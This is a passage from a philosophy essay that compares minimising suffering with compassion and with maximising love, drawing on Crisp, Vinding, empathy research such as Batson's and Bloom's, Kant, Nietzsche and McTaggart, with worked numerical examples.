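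Someone who defends the reduction can agree with this, because the claim is only about compassion. But on the guide reading, the question is what a compassionate *person* would want done, and she may have other kinds of goodwill. If the hospice is not an option, the woman with the £10,000 has to choose between the concerts and the family reunion. Only the reunion reduces suffering, so a negative utilitarian pays for it, even though the concerts would produce more happiness. A woman who is both compassionate and kind could choose either. She has to know how much the wish to relieve people should count against the wish to delight them.

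### Crisp's compassion principle

Crisp answers that question in an article about how to distribute benefits. He starts with an attractive idea he calls the priority view, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. But if the worst-off person always came first, we would have to give her a chocolate before relieving a thousand people whose pain is almost as serious as hers.

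Giving extra weight to the worse off without always putting them first leads to the opposite problem. Suppose raising someone from level 1 to level 2 has a value of 100, the next step has a value of 99, and so on down to 1 at the top. We can either relieve the pain of ten people at level 1, raising each by 50 levels, or give 15,000 people at level 98 a very good chocolate that raises each to 99. The pain relief is worth 37,750 in total and the chocolates are worth 3 × 15,000, or 45,000, so this weighting favours giving the chocolates.

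Reducing the weight of numbers among the well off could reverse that verdict, but Crisp thinks it misses a deeper problem. In his Beverly Hills example, ten rich people are at level 80 and 10,000 super-rich people are at level 90. A gift of fine wine can raise either the rich to 82 or the super-rich to 92. The rich are worse off, but Crisp sees no reason to give them priority. He would be indifferent between the two gifts even if the groups were the same size. He explains that priority comes from compassion, which is no longer appropriate once someone has enough.

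He therefore imagines an impartial spectator who is compassionate, and derives a rule with a threshold:

- Non-trivial benefits to people below the threshold take absolute priority over benefits to people above it.
- Below the threshold, a benefit matters more if it is larger, if more people receive it, and the worse off they are.
- Above the threshold, and for trivial benefits, nobody has priority. Crisp suggests that maximising total welfare is one plausible rule there.

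Crisp acknowledges that ordinary compassionate people would give a painkiller to a rich man with a bad headache. He calls this benevolence, and reserves "compassion" for the special weight given to badly off people. He also thinks the spectator should consider both a person's whole life and her present state, so a woman who has had an excellent life but is dying in pain can have a stronger claim to compassion than someone whose life has always been mediocre.

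This invented case compares his principle with the two utilitarian goals. A town can afford one of three projects: building a swimming pool for 1,000 prosperous residents, curing the mild headaches of 100 prosperous office workers, or opening a club for ten lonely pensioners. A person's level is her happiness minus her suffering, and the threshold is 25. The prosperous people are at level 80 and stay well above the threshold even during a headache. The pensioners are at level 10, mostly because their lives contain little pleasure.

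| Project | Gain for each person | Change in H | Change in S | Change in H − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1 more happiness | +1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |
| Headache cure | 3 less suffering | 0 | −300 | +300 |
| Pensioners' club | 8 more happiness, 2 less suffering | +80 | −20 | +100 |

The three goals rank the projects as follows, using total welfare above Crisp's threshold:

| Goal | Best | Second | Worst |
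|---|---|---|---|
| Total happiness minus suffering | Pool | Headache cure | Club |
| Least suffering | Headache cure | Club | Pool |
| Crisp's principle | Club | Pool | Headache cure |

Crisp cares about how badly off people are, and a life can be bad without being very painful, so he and the negative utilitarian disagree about the club. Vinding's principle would not rank the projects, because none of these people is suffering unbearably.

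Crisp's threshold has drawbacks. If it is again set at 25, his principle favours raising one person from 22 to 24 over raising any number of people from 26 to 100. He says this may not be as implausible as it seems, since compassion applies only to the one person, but the people at 26 are hardly better off than she is. He also does not fix the threshold precisely, though he suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. And if the threshold applies to animals, giving better biscuits to a contented dog at level 3 could take priority over relieving the considerable pain of a thousand humans at level 6. Crisp is willing to take that conclusion seriously, but most people would probably see it as a reason to tie compassion more closely to suffering.

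### When the long-run effects are unknown

If the goal is to minimise suffering, all future suffering counts. Ending a war a month early changes who meets whom, which children are born and what they go on to do, and the effects may continue for centuries. If unforeseen good and bad effects are equally likely, they cancel out, and we can choose by the foreseeable benefits. Some philosophers think we don't know enough to say they are equally likely. On this view, known as long-term cluelessness, we have no idea which actions make the long-term future better or worse, so we can't use the goal of minimising suffering to choose between them.

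Vinding doubts that we are so ignorant of long-run consequences, but he offers a reply in case we are. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he proposes that we respond to suffering as a virtuous person would. He imagines a general who can immediately stop his soldiers from torturing people on a large scale. The moral theories the general normally relies on give him no guidance, because he cannot predict the long-run consequences. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway.

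This approach can still favour effective help. Vinding thinks it may be more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10, even with no idea which choice reduces suffering more over all time. For the same reason, he would prefer a charity with a strong record of preventing suffering to a random one. He concedes that the approach has no clear and simple rules, and regards it partly as a safety net for when other theories fail.

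A negative utilitarian could avoid the problem by giving some weight to views that consider only a limited range of consequences, as Vinding suggests in his earlier essay *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*. She would then stop the torture too. If she insists on counting every consequence, she has no reason to stop it. The compassionate general still has a reason, because he knows what is happening to these prisoners and can end it, while he has no idea whom he might harm or help in three hundred years.

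### Where the reduction holds

Compassion and the goal of least suffering must agree on some choices. The options have to involve the same people, differ only in how much those people can be expected to suffer, and not require anyone to do wrong. We can then list the amounts of suffering under each option from largest to smallest. If no amount in one list is larger than the amount in the same position in the other, and at least one is smaller, an impartially compassionate person will prefer the option with the smaller amounts.

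For example, suppose one treatment plan leaves Ann with 7 units of pain and Ben with 3, and another leaves Ann with 2 and Ben with 6. Listed from most to least pain, the first plan gives 7 and 3, and the second gives 6 and 2. The second plan is better because it has the lower number in each position, although Ben would prefer the first. The better option under this test always has the smaller total, so a negative utilitarian would also choose the second plan.

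The test doesn't settle the doctor's earlier choice between (9, 0) and (5, 5), because the first list starts higher and ends lower. Compassion is compatible with either plan, while negative utilitarianism requires the first. A hospice with only half the morphine it needs may face the same choice on a larger scale, between full relief for twenty patients and partial relief for all forty.

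## Whom compassion helps and what it costs the helper

In practice, compassion usually leads people to help when they notice someone suffering and feel sorry for them. Nurses who are short of morphine, for example, rarely begin by listing everyone's pain. More often, one of them hears a patient groan and goes to help him. To minimise suffering, they would have to help wherever they could prevent the most suffering, regardless of who was groaning.

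Compassion can mislead people from the start about whom to help. The *Mencius*, a Confucian classic, tells of a king who saw an ox on its way to be sacrificed and could not bear its distress. He told his men to spare the ox and use a sheep he had not seen.

Psychologists have mostly studied what happens after someone notices a person in need. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Daniel Batson claims that sympathy, compassion and similar feelings for that person produce a motive whose ultimate goal is the person's welfare. He thinks 35 years of laboratory experiments support this quite strongly. If he is right, people who help out of compassion aren't doing it just to make themselves feel better. But the motive is directed at one person, and someone can have it without caring about total happiness or suffering.

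### Moving one child up the list

*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) reports two experiments on what people do when helping one person would set others back. In one, participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill child on a waiting list for help. The researchers told some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All of them could then ask to move her into the group that would get help immediately, which would make other children wait longer. About three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings did so, compared with a third of those who had listened objectively.

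Batson calls this a conflict between compassion and justice. A negative utilitarian would object to the move only if it increased total suffering, which depends on how much the other children suffer from waiting. Suppose getting help early spares Sheri 5 units of suffering and makes three other children wait. If the delay causes each of them 2 units of suffering, the total rises by 1. If it causes each of them 1 unit, the total falls by 2. A participant who imagines only Sheri's feelings will feel the same in both cases.

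The experiment is weaker evidence against compassion as an ideal, because an impartially compassionate person would also imagine the children further up the list, and the participants had heard an interview with only one child. It does suggest that a strong feeling about whoever has our attention is a poor basis for decisions, even for someone who cares about everybody.

### A face or a statistic

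In 1987 a small girl known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent over $700,000 for her. People also gave more than $48,000 to save a dog stranded on a ship near Hawaii. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) uses these cases to introduce the "identifiable victim effect", a tendency to give more to a particular victim than to victims who appear only as numbers.

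They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars each for filling in an unrelated survey. Each participant then received a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and short description of a little girl, and others had facts about starvation in Africa. Half of the participants first read a brief lesson about how people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The average donations were:

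| Letter | Without the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and story of one girl | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics about starvation | $1.17 | $1.26 |

All the letters said that donations would help relieve the same food crisis, so the girl's picture shouldn't have changed anyone's view of what a dollar would achieve. The lesson made people's giving more consistent, but only because those who saw her picture gave less. Across both letters, the average donation fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

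Small and her co-authors point out that there is no correct amount to give, so we can't tell from the inconsistency alone whether people give too much to identified victims or too little to the others. But if a dollar relieves more suffering when spent on famine relief than when an American student keeps it, a negative utilitarian should prefer the inconsistent donors because they give more. A charity that shares her goal should show donors a picture of an identified victim and not teach them about the inconsistency.

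However, the effect may not exist. FORRT's register of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maier, Wong and Feldman, and records it as a failure. They found that whether the victim was identifiable explained none of the variation in giving, with a confidence interval that reached only 0.3 per cent. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis, which combined 41 effects from 22 experiments, had already found a weak average correlation of 0.05. When Maier and his co-authors reanalysed those studies to allow for journals' preference for positive results, the correlation shrank to 0.002.

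Baby Jessica received $700,000 in donations, but one famous rescue is weak evidence of how much identified victims generally receive, because those who receive nothing do not become famous.

### One child or eight

A related claim is that compassion weakens as the number of people in need grows. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues think this can begin as soon as there are two people in need. They asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would hypothetically give to a seven-year-old girl called Rokia, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both. The students offered an average of 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to both together.

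The gap was smaller with real money. Another 168 students gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to the pair. This difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction chosen in advance. In another study, 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children and gave an average of 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor respectively.

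The researchers could also make the decline disappear. They asked 131 students about hypothetical donations and presented some of the groups as a family, all in one photograph:

| Children described as | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| One family | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

Eight hungry children are equally hungry whether or not they are siblings. If this result holds up, people respond partly to how many separate things they have to think about, which is irrelevant to S. Even so, the family of eight got only 0.3 kronor more than the single child.

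Giving less to a larger group is not always a mistake. If £10 buys the same food whether one child eats it or two share it, the number of children may make little difference to how much suffering the gift relieves. Kogut and Ritov avoided this problem in an earlier experiment. They asked people to contribute towards treatment for either one sick child or eight, and the same total would save the one or all eight. Anyone who wanted to minimise suffering should have been keener to help the group, but people gave far more when asked to help a single child.

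A replication of one of Kogut and Ritov's studies, with 1,835 American adults, found no such difference. The participants imagined having $5 to give and offered about $3 on average, whether one child or eight needed the drug. Many offered the whole $5, which may have hidden some differences. They also offered less for named Russian children than for named American ones. Their giving still didn't follow negative utilitarianism, because they treated eight lives as worth no more than one and a Russian child as worth less than an American.

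The evidence for fading is better when many studies are combined. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, concludes that people help larger groups less. It finds no significant effect of group size on empathic concern, but people faced with a larger group expect to feel less good about helping and think their help will make less difference.

This makes "compassion fade" a doubtful name. Västfjäll and his colleagues measured how positive people felt about donating, and in one study they recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling. These measures may capture the pleasure of helping better than they capture the wish for a child's hunger to end. A donor can be just as sorry for eight children as for one and still give less, because £5 seems pointless against so much need. Telling her what £5 buys might remedy this.

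Compassion for one person can even reduce the expected number of deaths. In the last study in *Compassion Fade*, 559 students at the University of Oregon imagined choosing a plan for dealing with a toxic leak. One plan had an even chance of killing 60 people or 40, an average of 50. The other had an even chance of killing 150 or nobody, an average of 75. Support for the two was close to equal. But when the better outcome of the risky plan included the death of one named engineer, John Davis, only 34 per cent chose it. His death adds only half a death to that plan's average, but the students who changed sides because of him moved to the safer plan, which they should already have preferred because its average was lower.

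### Seeing the options together

It is hard to judge from a number alone whether a problem is large. Small and her co-authors explain that ten deaths seem like many in a community of 200 but few in a population of millions. For *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, Erlandsson (2021) ran ten studies with 9,187 participants. Some judged a single medical aid project, some compared two, and some had to choose between two. When people saw only one project, the proportion of patients it would rescue was the easiest feature to judge.

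People who see several appeals at once can compare the number of victims in each. In *Compassion for all*, Meier examined GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site that displays many appeals side by side, and found that appeals for larger groups of victims raised more money. The study adjusts for the type of campaign and its description, but larger groups may also have more relatives and friends to share the appeal, so compassion may not explain all of the difference.

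The woman with the £10,000 already knows her options are the hospice, the town and the family, so she can compare how many people each gift would help and by how much. A donor who gives to whichever charity comes to the door never makes that comparison. Someone guided by compassion for everyone has a reason to look for alternatives herself, because people she hasn't noticed may also need her help.

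### Less feeling or better-informed feeling

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks we would do better with less empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2016) he compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and leaves out everyone else. We feel it most readily for people who resemble us or are close by, and it doesn't reliably increase with the number of people who need help. He recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people without feeling their pain, and working out how best to help them.

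Bloom uses "empathy" to mean feeling what another person feels, so he is not attacking compassion as Tania Singer defines it. But compassion without shared pain can also leave people out. A donor may feel nothing but warmth towards Rokia and still forget Moussa. The "rational" part of Bloom's proposal protects against this, and a negative utilitarian would ask why compassion is needed at all.

In *Is Love All We Need?*, a chapter of his book on effective altruism, Peter Singer gives reasoning much of the credit for donors' willingness to help distant strangers. Donors can see that a stranger's suffering matters as much as anyone else's without feeling strongly about that stranger. On this view, the woman can recognise that her money would reduce suffering most at the hospice even if the hospice doesn't move her.

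Joseph Butler argued that we need compassion much as we need hunger and pain. Without those feelings, we would neglect our bodies even if we knew they needed food and protection. Compassion likewise makes other people's needs hard to ignore. The experiment with the little girl's picture seems to support him, because thinking about the inconsistency made people give less without making them care more about the statistics. But that work failed to replicate, so the support is weak.

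People can also use feeling to decide how much to give and reasoning to decide where. A donor moved by a photograph might give £50 to a programme that relieves 1 unit of suffering per £10, relieving 5 units in total. A less moved donor might give only £20, but to a programme that relieves 3 units per £10, relieving 6. If the first donor gave his £50 to the second programme, he would relieve 15.

People could certainly give more to charity than they do. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) report in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that the median amount given to charity in Britain is £168 a year. Many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income, which would be £2,700 for someone on the median salary. The four most widely supported causes were children, medical research, animals and hospices. None of these is focused on poor countries, where money can arguably do the most good.

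Their paper mainly aims to separate two parts of utilitarian thinking. Impartial beneficence is a willingness to promote everyone's well-being equally, even at great personal sacrifice. Instrumental harm is a willingness to hurt or kill innocent people when this leads to a better result overall. Earlier researchers mostly used dilemmas about killing one person to save several, so they measured only instrumental harm and got the odd result that people with stronger psychopathic traits tended to give more "utilitarian" answers.

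The new questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, measures attitudes to both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. Among ordinary people, the two attitudes were independent of each other. People with more empathic concern tended to favour impartial beneficence more and instrumental harm less. The link between empathic concern and impartial beneficence counts somewhat against a simple reading of Bloom, but it doesn't refute him. The questionnaire records attitudes over a broad range of cases, whereas Batson's participants had just spent several minutes imagining one child's feelings. After doing that, even someone who sincerely believes that all children count equally can move Sheri up the list.

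The result suggests that compassionate people will often agree with a negative utilitarian about giving to distant strangers, but that they are less likely to approve of the painful experiment on an unwilling man. But among moral philosophers the two attitudes were closely linked, perhaps because philosophers try to accept everything that follows from the theories they accept.

### When two people suffer instead of one

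Compassion can hurt, and a negative utilitarian has to count the helper's pain too. Immanuel Kant makes the point in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Suppose my friend is suffering and I can do nothing for him. If I let his pain infect me through my imagination, two people suffer although the misfortune has struck only one. Kant concludes that we can't have a duty to do good from compassion, because we can't have a duty to increase the evils in the world. (McTaggart similarly remarked that sympathy can cost more happiness than it gives.)

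Kant is, unusually, reasoning like a negative utilitarian here, so his point is easy to write in those terms. Let c be the pain that compassion causes the helper, r the suffering that her help would relieve, and p the probability that her compassion leads her to help when she otherwise wouldn't have. The expected change in S is:

c − (p × r)

In Kant's example p is zero, so compassion only adds pain. If a nurse's compassion causes her 1 unit of suffering and gives her an even chance of relieving 6, S falls by 2 on average.

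Compassion is less likely to reduce total suffering when many people feel it and few act on it. Imagine that 100,000 people watch a television report about the hospice, and one in a hundred sends £10. That raises £10,000, enough for the morphine, which relieves 60 units of suffering. The report reduces total suffering only if the average viewer's pang is below 0.0006 units, which is 1/2,500 of the 1.5 units each of the forty patients is spared. A brief pang may well be that small compared with days of severe pain, but a film that upset its viewers for a week might cause more suffering than it relieved.

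Kant thinks we have an indirect duty to cultivate our sympathetic feelings, and that we should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves the pain of seeing them. He says nature gave us these feelings to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. In the formula's terms, someone who avoids sickrooms lowers c but may lower p even more.

Also, p is zero less often than Kant's example suggests. In *Illness*, the philosopher Havi Carel describes how lonely and powerless she felt when a health professional who showed no empathy carried out her medical tests. She thinks sick people fare much better if others acknowledge what they have lost. A friend who can't cure them can still do that. Whether the friend has to share their pain, or only show that he cares, is a separate question.

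Friedrich Nietzsche goes further, saying in *Daybreak* (1881) that pity increases suffering in the world and that humanity would perish if pity ruled for a single day. In *The Antichrist* he says that pity makes suffering contagious and drains people of strength. A nurse drained in this way is unhappy and may also be less able to help her next patient.

But Nietzsche did not want suffering minimised. In *The Gay Science* he complains that people who rush to help know nothing of what a misfortune means to the sufferer, who may need it to grow. A negative utilitarian can accept his claim about contagion if the evidence supports it, but his claim about growth matters to her only if the growth prevents worse suffering later. Someone guided by love might give growth more weight, for instance when deciding whether to pay off an adult son's debts again.

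Śāntideva considers the same objection that Kant raises. An opponent asks why anyone should make an effort to arouse compassion, since it brings so much suffering. Śāntideva replies that this pain is small compared with the suffering of the world. His remark about one person suffering to spare many others is part of this reply, which supports reading it as being about the helper's own pain. The argument works if c is smaller than p × r, so it justifies compassion that leads to help, but it doesn't answer Kant's point about a friend nobody can help.

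Śāntideva also suggests that the helper's loss shrinks with practice. He says that people who have trained their minds in this way delight in other beings' release, and plunge into the deepest hell to help them as geese plunge into a pool of lotuses. If this is even roughly true of ordinary people, c could fall close to zero, or the helper might end up happier than before.

### Training people to feel compassion without distress

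Tania Singer recounts that early brain research on this question compared Buddhist monks and other experienced meditators with novices. Differences between the groups don't show that meditation caused them, because people who choose to meditate for decades may have been unusual to begin with. Studies that train beginners give better evidence of what meditation does.

Olga Klimecki, Singer and their colleagues trained 25 women with no experience of meditation, first in empathy and then in compassion. Each course took six hours in one day, and the women were encouraged to practise at home. A comparison group of 28 women took two matching memory courses. Both groups watched videos, some more emotional than others. According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, the empathy course increased both empathy and negative feelings. The compassion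 course that followed increased positive feelings and reduced the rise in negative ones.

Brain scans also differed between the two stages. After the empathy course, activity increased in the anterior insula and anterior midcingulate cortex, which also respond to one's own pain. After the compassion course, it increased in different areas, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum, which researchers associate with reward.

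This is encouraging for anyone who wants to care about people without being miserable. It suggests that Kant's second sufferer is a product of empathic distress, which training can separate from concern for the person in pain. However, the study had only 53 participants, all women, and the researchers did not assign them to groups at random. The women also knew which kind of course they had taken, and this may have led those who had spent a day practising warmth to report feeling warm. How much each woman practised was unrelated to any of the results, which is surprising if the practice caused them.

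*Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports a randomised trial of training delivered by app. Compassion for others rose by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the group, and compassion for oneself rose by 0.30 to 0.44. According to the paper, earlier studies found less consistent results for compassion towards others, partly because they seldom measured it.

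Expectations may account for some of an effect this size. *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial designed to address this. One group followed a four-week compassion meditation programme on a smartphone. Another took a placebo that the researchers presented as oxytocin, a hormone that supposedly increases compassion. A third became more familiar with people who were suffering. The last two groups are a much better comparison than a memory course, but the trial had only 57 participants, or about 19 in each group. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 in each group.

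A negative utilitarian would care more about what people do after compassion training than about how much better they feel. Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer gave 27 women a one-day compassion course and 32 others a memory course, and reported that the compassion group became more helpful in a computer game. Helping another player in a game is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a salary or a weekend, so the study shows at most that the training does not make people passive.

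Compassion can also grow stronger without extending to more people. Buddhist teachers commonly have people begin with someone they love and extend the same goodwill to strangers and eventually to enemies, which is meant to correct the partiality that Bloom complains about. The studies of distress and warmth don't test whether it does. A useful experiment would give Batson's waiting list to people who had completed this training and see whether they still moved Sheri ahead of the other children. If the training only made them feel more warmly towards the child they had just heard, they might feel better about moving her ahead and do it more often.

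## Love as an amount to be increased

Suppose a meditation app made people feel warmer towards those they already love but changed nothing about how they treated anyone. A negative utilitarian would value the warmth only if it made someone less miserable. If "maximise love" means increasing the amount of love in the world, the extra warmth is a gain in itself.

The fullest defence of valuing love in this way comes from J. M. E. McTaggart, a Cambridge philosopher who believed that time and matter are unreal and that reality consists of persons who love one another. He set out his theory of value in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence*, published in 1927, two years after his death. People who reject his metaphysics can still use most of the theory.

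### What McTaggart wanted more of

For McTaggart, love is an emotion towards a particular person. *Love and Ethics in the Works of J. M. E. McTaggart* (Bieber 2014) reports that a sense of intimate union with that person is both necessary and sufficient for it. In his view, we can love people we do not think good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart* adds that he distinguished love from benevolence, which he considered a desire, not an emotion. So love in his sense differs from what VanderWeele calls contributory love. A woman who buys morphine for forty strangers may have plenty of goodwill towards them, but her goodwill adds nothing to the total amount of love in McTaggart's sense unless she also feels united with them.

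She can't add to the total by an effort of will either. McTaggart thought a man can decide to act as if he loved his wife, but can't make himself love her by deciding to. Anyone who wants more love in the world therefore has to work indirectly, for example by paying for air fares.

McTaggart had gone further as a younger man, arguing in *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology* (1901) that as life became perfect, knowledge and will would die away and only love would remain. But he warned that trying to live up to this supreme good regardless of present circumstances would probably do harm, and he advised people to base their moral decisions on happiness instead.

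By the time McTaggart wrote *The Nature of Existence*, he recognised knowledge, virtue, pleasure and "fullness of life" as goods besides love. By "fullness of life" he meant how much a person is conscious of and how intensely. He still thought love was supreme, so he had to explain how one good among several could be supreme.

McTaggart rejected the idea that the other goods depend on love. A hermit who loves nobody can still know a lot of mathematics, and his knowledge is good. McTaggart was more attracted to the idea that love is incommensurably better than everything else, but rejected that too. It would mean that becoming very slightly fonder of a cousin was worth more to a lonely, ignorant man than any amount of happiness and learning. C. D. Broad, who wrote a long commentary on McTaggart, calls this ridiculous.

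### A limit on every good except love

McTaggart suggested instead that a large enough amount of love is better than any possible amount of another good. This could be true if the value of other goods levels off as their amount increases, while the value of love keeps growing in proportion to its amount.

He gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose x units of knowledge are worth 100(1 − 2^(−x/10)) and x units of love are worth x. Each additional ten units of knowledge then halves the gap between the total value of knowledge and 100.

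| Amount | Value of knowledge | Value of love |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 75 | 20 |
| 50 | 96.9 | 50 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 200 | Just under 100 | 200 |

More knowledge always adds some value, but its total value never reaches 100, so more than 100 units of love outweigh any amount of knowledge. If virtue, pleasure and fullness of life each also had a limit of 100, more than 400 units of love would outweigh all four goods together.

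Whether someone should choose love or knowledge depends on how much knowledge she already has. If she has 10 units of knowledge and can have one more unit of either good, she should choose knowledge, which adds about 3.3 to her total, whereas love adds only 1. Once she has 28 units of knowledge, the extra unit of love adds more. So a student might do better to keep studying, while a professor who has studied for forty years should spend time with her friends.

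### What the argument assumes

McTaggart assumes that we can compare amounts of love and knowledge on one scale of value, at least roughly. He also needs the value of the other goods to have a limit. It isn't enough for each new unit to add less than the one before. If the first unit of knowledge added 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, the additions would keep shrinking but the total would still grow past any number. (It would take more than 10⁴³ units to reach 100, so nobody would notice.)

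It is plausible that the value of knowledge has a limit. Once people know the most important facts, only trivia is left, and McTaggart himself wrote of facts that no sane man would find interesting. A limit seems less plausible for virtue. Bieber sees no good reason to think that love is the only good whose value keeps growing, and mentions virtue as another possible example. Hastings Rashdall, a philosopher who corresponded with McTaggart about this in 1906, ranked virtue highest.

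Even someone who always acts rightly could be more virtuous. As Broad explains in *Examination of McTaggart's Philosophy*, virtue also depends on how someone would act under greater temptation, and temptation could always be stronger. This doesn't show whether each increase in virtue matters as much as the last, and McTaggart gives no argument that later increases matter less. He doesn't claim to prove that love is supreme, and thinks we have to judge by reflecting on love and the other goods.

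Bieber has a better case for saying that more love always adds value. He gives the example of a grandmother with ten grandchildren. It would be odd to call her love for an eleventh trivial because she already loves the others. The argument would still hold if each new love added slightly less value. If x units of love were worth 10√x, for instance, love would still pass the limit of 100 beyond 100 units.

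The argument also doesn't establish how much love people can have. McTaggart did not claim that he or anyone else had reached the point where love outweighs any amount of another good. If people can have at most 60 units of love, then on the figures above, 14 units of knowledge are worth more. A person could therefore accept the whole theory and never face a choice in which it implies that she should put love before everything else.

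### Why pain is different

McTaggart doubted that love could outweigh pain, however great. Even if pleasure has only limited value, it doesn't follow that pain has only limited disvalue. In Broad's illustration, five minutes of very intense love might be worth more than five minutes of any pleasure, but five minutes of sufficiently intense pain could still outweigh the love. Although hatred is the opposite of love, McTaggart didn't give it the special place among evils that he gave love among goods.

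If the badness of pain grows in proportion to its amount, enough of either love or pain can outweigh any given amount of the other. Bieber draws this as a graph on which a unit of pain counts twice as much as a unit of love, so 50 units of pain cancel 100 units of love. Vinding would reject this for unbearable suffering, which he thinks no amount of any good can outweigh.

The woman with the £10,000 could therefore agree with McTaggart and still buy the morphine. If we treat the earlier figures as amounts of value, the morphine is worth 65 and the reunion 45 before she counts any love. The reunion has to add more than 20 units of love to be the better choice. If suffering counts double, the morphine is worth 125 and the reunion 60, so the reunion has to add more than 65.

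Someone who wanted only to maximise L would ignore these sums and pay the air fares as long as the flights produced more love. McTaggart's view does not support that policy, because he also counted pain.

### A long life that is barely pleasant

McTaggart compared a million years of brilliant life with a much longer "oyster-like" life that contains only slightly more good than bad. Both have finite value, but the oyster-like life's total keeps growing for as long as it lasts. If the brilliant life is worth 500 units a year, its total is 500 million. An oyster-like life worth 0.01 units a year would pass that total after 50 billion years.

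He accepted this conclusion, though he knew that some moralists would find it repugnant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw no reason to think that "repugnance in this case would be right". He thought people who preferred the brilliant life were making two mistakes: they could easily picture the difference in quality between the lives but not the difference between two enormous lengths of time, and they cared too little about the very distant future.

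Broad agrees that people make these mistakes but still doubts that it would be wrong to choose even fifty brilliant years over a billion years as a moderately happy oyster. McTaggart starts from the principle that, other things being equal, the value of a state varies with how long it lasts. Broad replies that other things are not equal here, because a human being can reason and reflect on her own feelings. Her life can also have a shape, like an opera, while the oyster's is more like one note on a tin whistle.

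Broad also suggests that value might level off over time. In one of his formulas, a steady state that has lasted for t years is worth V × t/(t + b), where V is the limit and b is the number of years it takes to reach half of V. If V is 1,000 and b is 100, the oyster's life is worth 500 after a century and 909 after a thousand years, and it never overtakes a life worth more than 1,000.

The oyster also makes it harder to say in what sense love is supreme. If the value of pleasure levels off as the total amount grows, as on Bieber's graph, the value of the oyster's pleasure has a limit however long it lives, and the oyster's life can never be better than a life with enough love. But then McTaggart is wrong to say that the longer life must eventually be better. Broad avoids the contradiction by taking McTaggart to mean that there is a limit to the value a person can get from intense pleasure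 *in a given time*, so more time brings more value.

On Broad's interpretation, however, McTaggart claims much less for love. Suppose an hour of pleasure can never be worth more than 100. An hour of love worth 200 is then better than any hour of pleasure, but a mild pleasure worth 1 an hour adds up to more in just over eight days.

### Faint love in large amounts

If love is added up, enough mild love can outweigh a deep love, just as enough mild pleasure can outweigh an intense one. If a woman loves her husband with an intensity of 100 for fifty years, her love totals 5,000. A mild fondness with an intensity of 1 would exceed that total in its 5,001st year. Nobody lives that long, but 5,001 people who each felt this fondness for one year would also exceed it.

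In *The Individualism of Value* (1908), McTaggart argues that only conscious beings and their states have value. A community is not a conscious being, so for him the value in it is the sum of the value in its members' lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore applies his remark about repugnance to the case of populations, where millions of lives barely worth living could contain more value than a few magnificent ones.

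Suppose a town council can pay either for counselling that would save twenty marriages or for a street party at which 5,000 residents would each become slightly fonder of one neighbour. If the counselling adds 100 units of love for each of the forty spouses and the party adds 1 unit for each resident, the counselling adds 4,000 units and the party adds 5,000. A council that wants to maximise total love should therefore hold the party.

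People who turn to love because they dislike the way small pleasures can add up to outweigh a patient's agony may be disappointed that small amounts of love add up in the same way. McTaggart's levelling-off doesn't prevent this, because love is the only good he exempts from it.

The council could count only love of at least a certain depth, say 20 units. That would rule out the party, but 201 friendships in which one person gains 20 units would still outweigh the counselling. This result is easier to accept, since a town with many good friendships is hardly repugnant. The council would still have to explain why a fondness of 19 units counts for nothing.

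Broad's comparison with an opera may offer a better answer. A long marriage can include a courtship, quarrels and forgiveness, and its value may depend on how these fit together. If so, perhaps no number of pleasant chats between neighbours would equal its value. But then the value of love is not proportional to its amount, and "as much love as possible" does not adequately describe the goal.

### Ways of adding love up

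Love can increase by becoming more intense, lasting longer or reaching more people. In the rest of this section, a "relationship" is one person's love for one other person, so a couple who love each other count as two relationships and an unrequited love counts as one.

Suppose a charity for lonely people can afford one of three schemes. A dating agency would create five happy couples. A shared house would make ten people friends with one another. A visiting service would lead thirty pensioners to love their visitors, who are kind but do not love them back. The total in the last column is the number of relationships multiplied by their intensity and by how many years they last.

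| Scheme | People who love someone | Relationships | Intensity | Years | Total love |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating agency | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Shared house | 10 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 4,500 |
| Visiting service | 30 | 30 | 12 | 15 | 5,400 |

The dating agency produces the most intense love and the largest total. The shared house produces the most relationships, and the visiting service reaches the most people and lasts longest. All three schemes increase love, so the charity can't choose between them until it knows which of these it wants to maximise.

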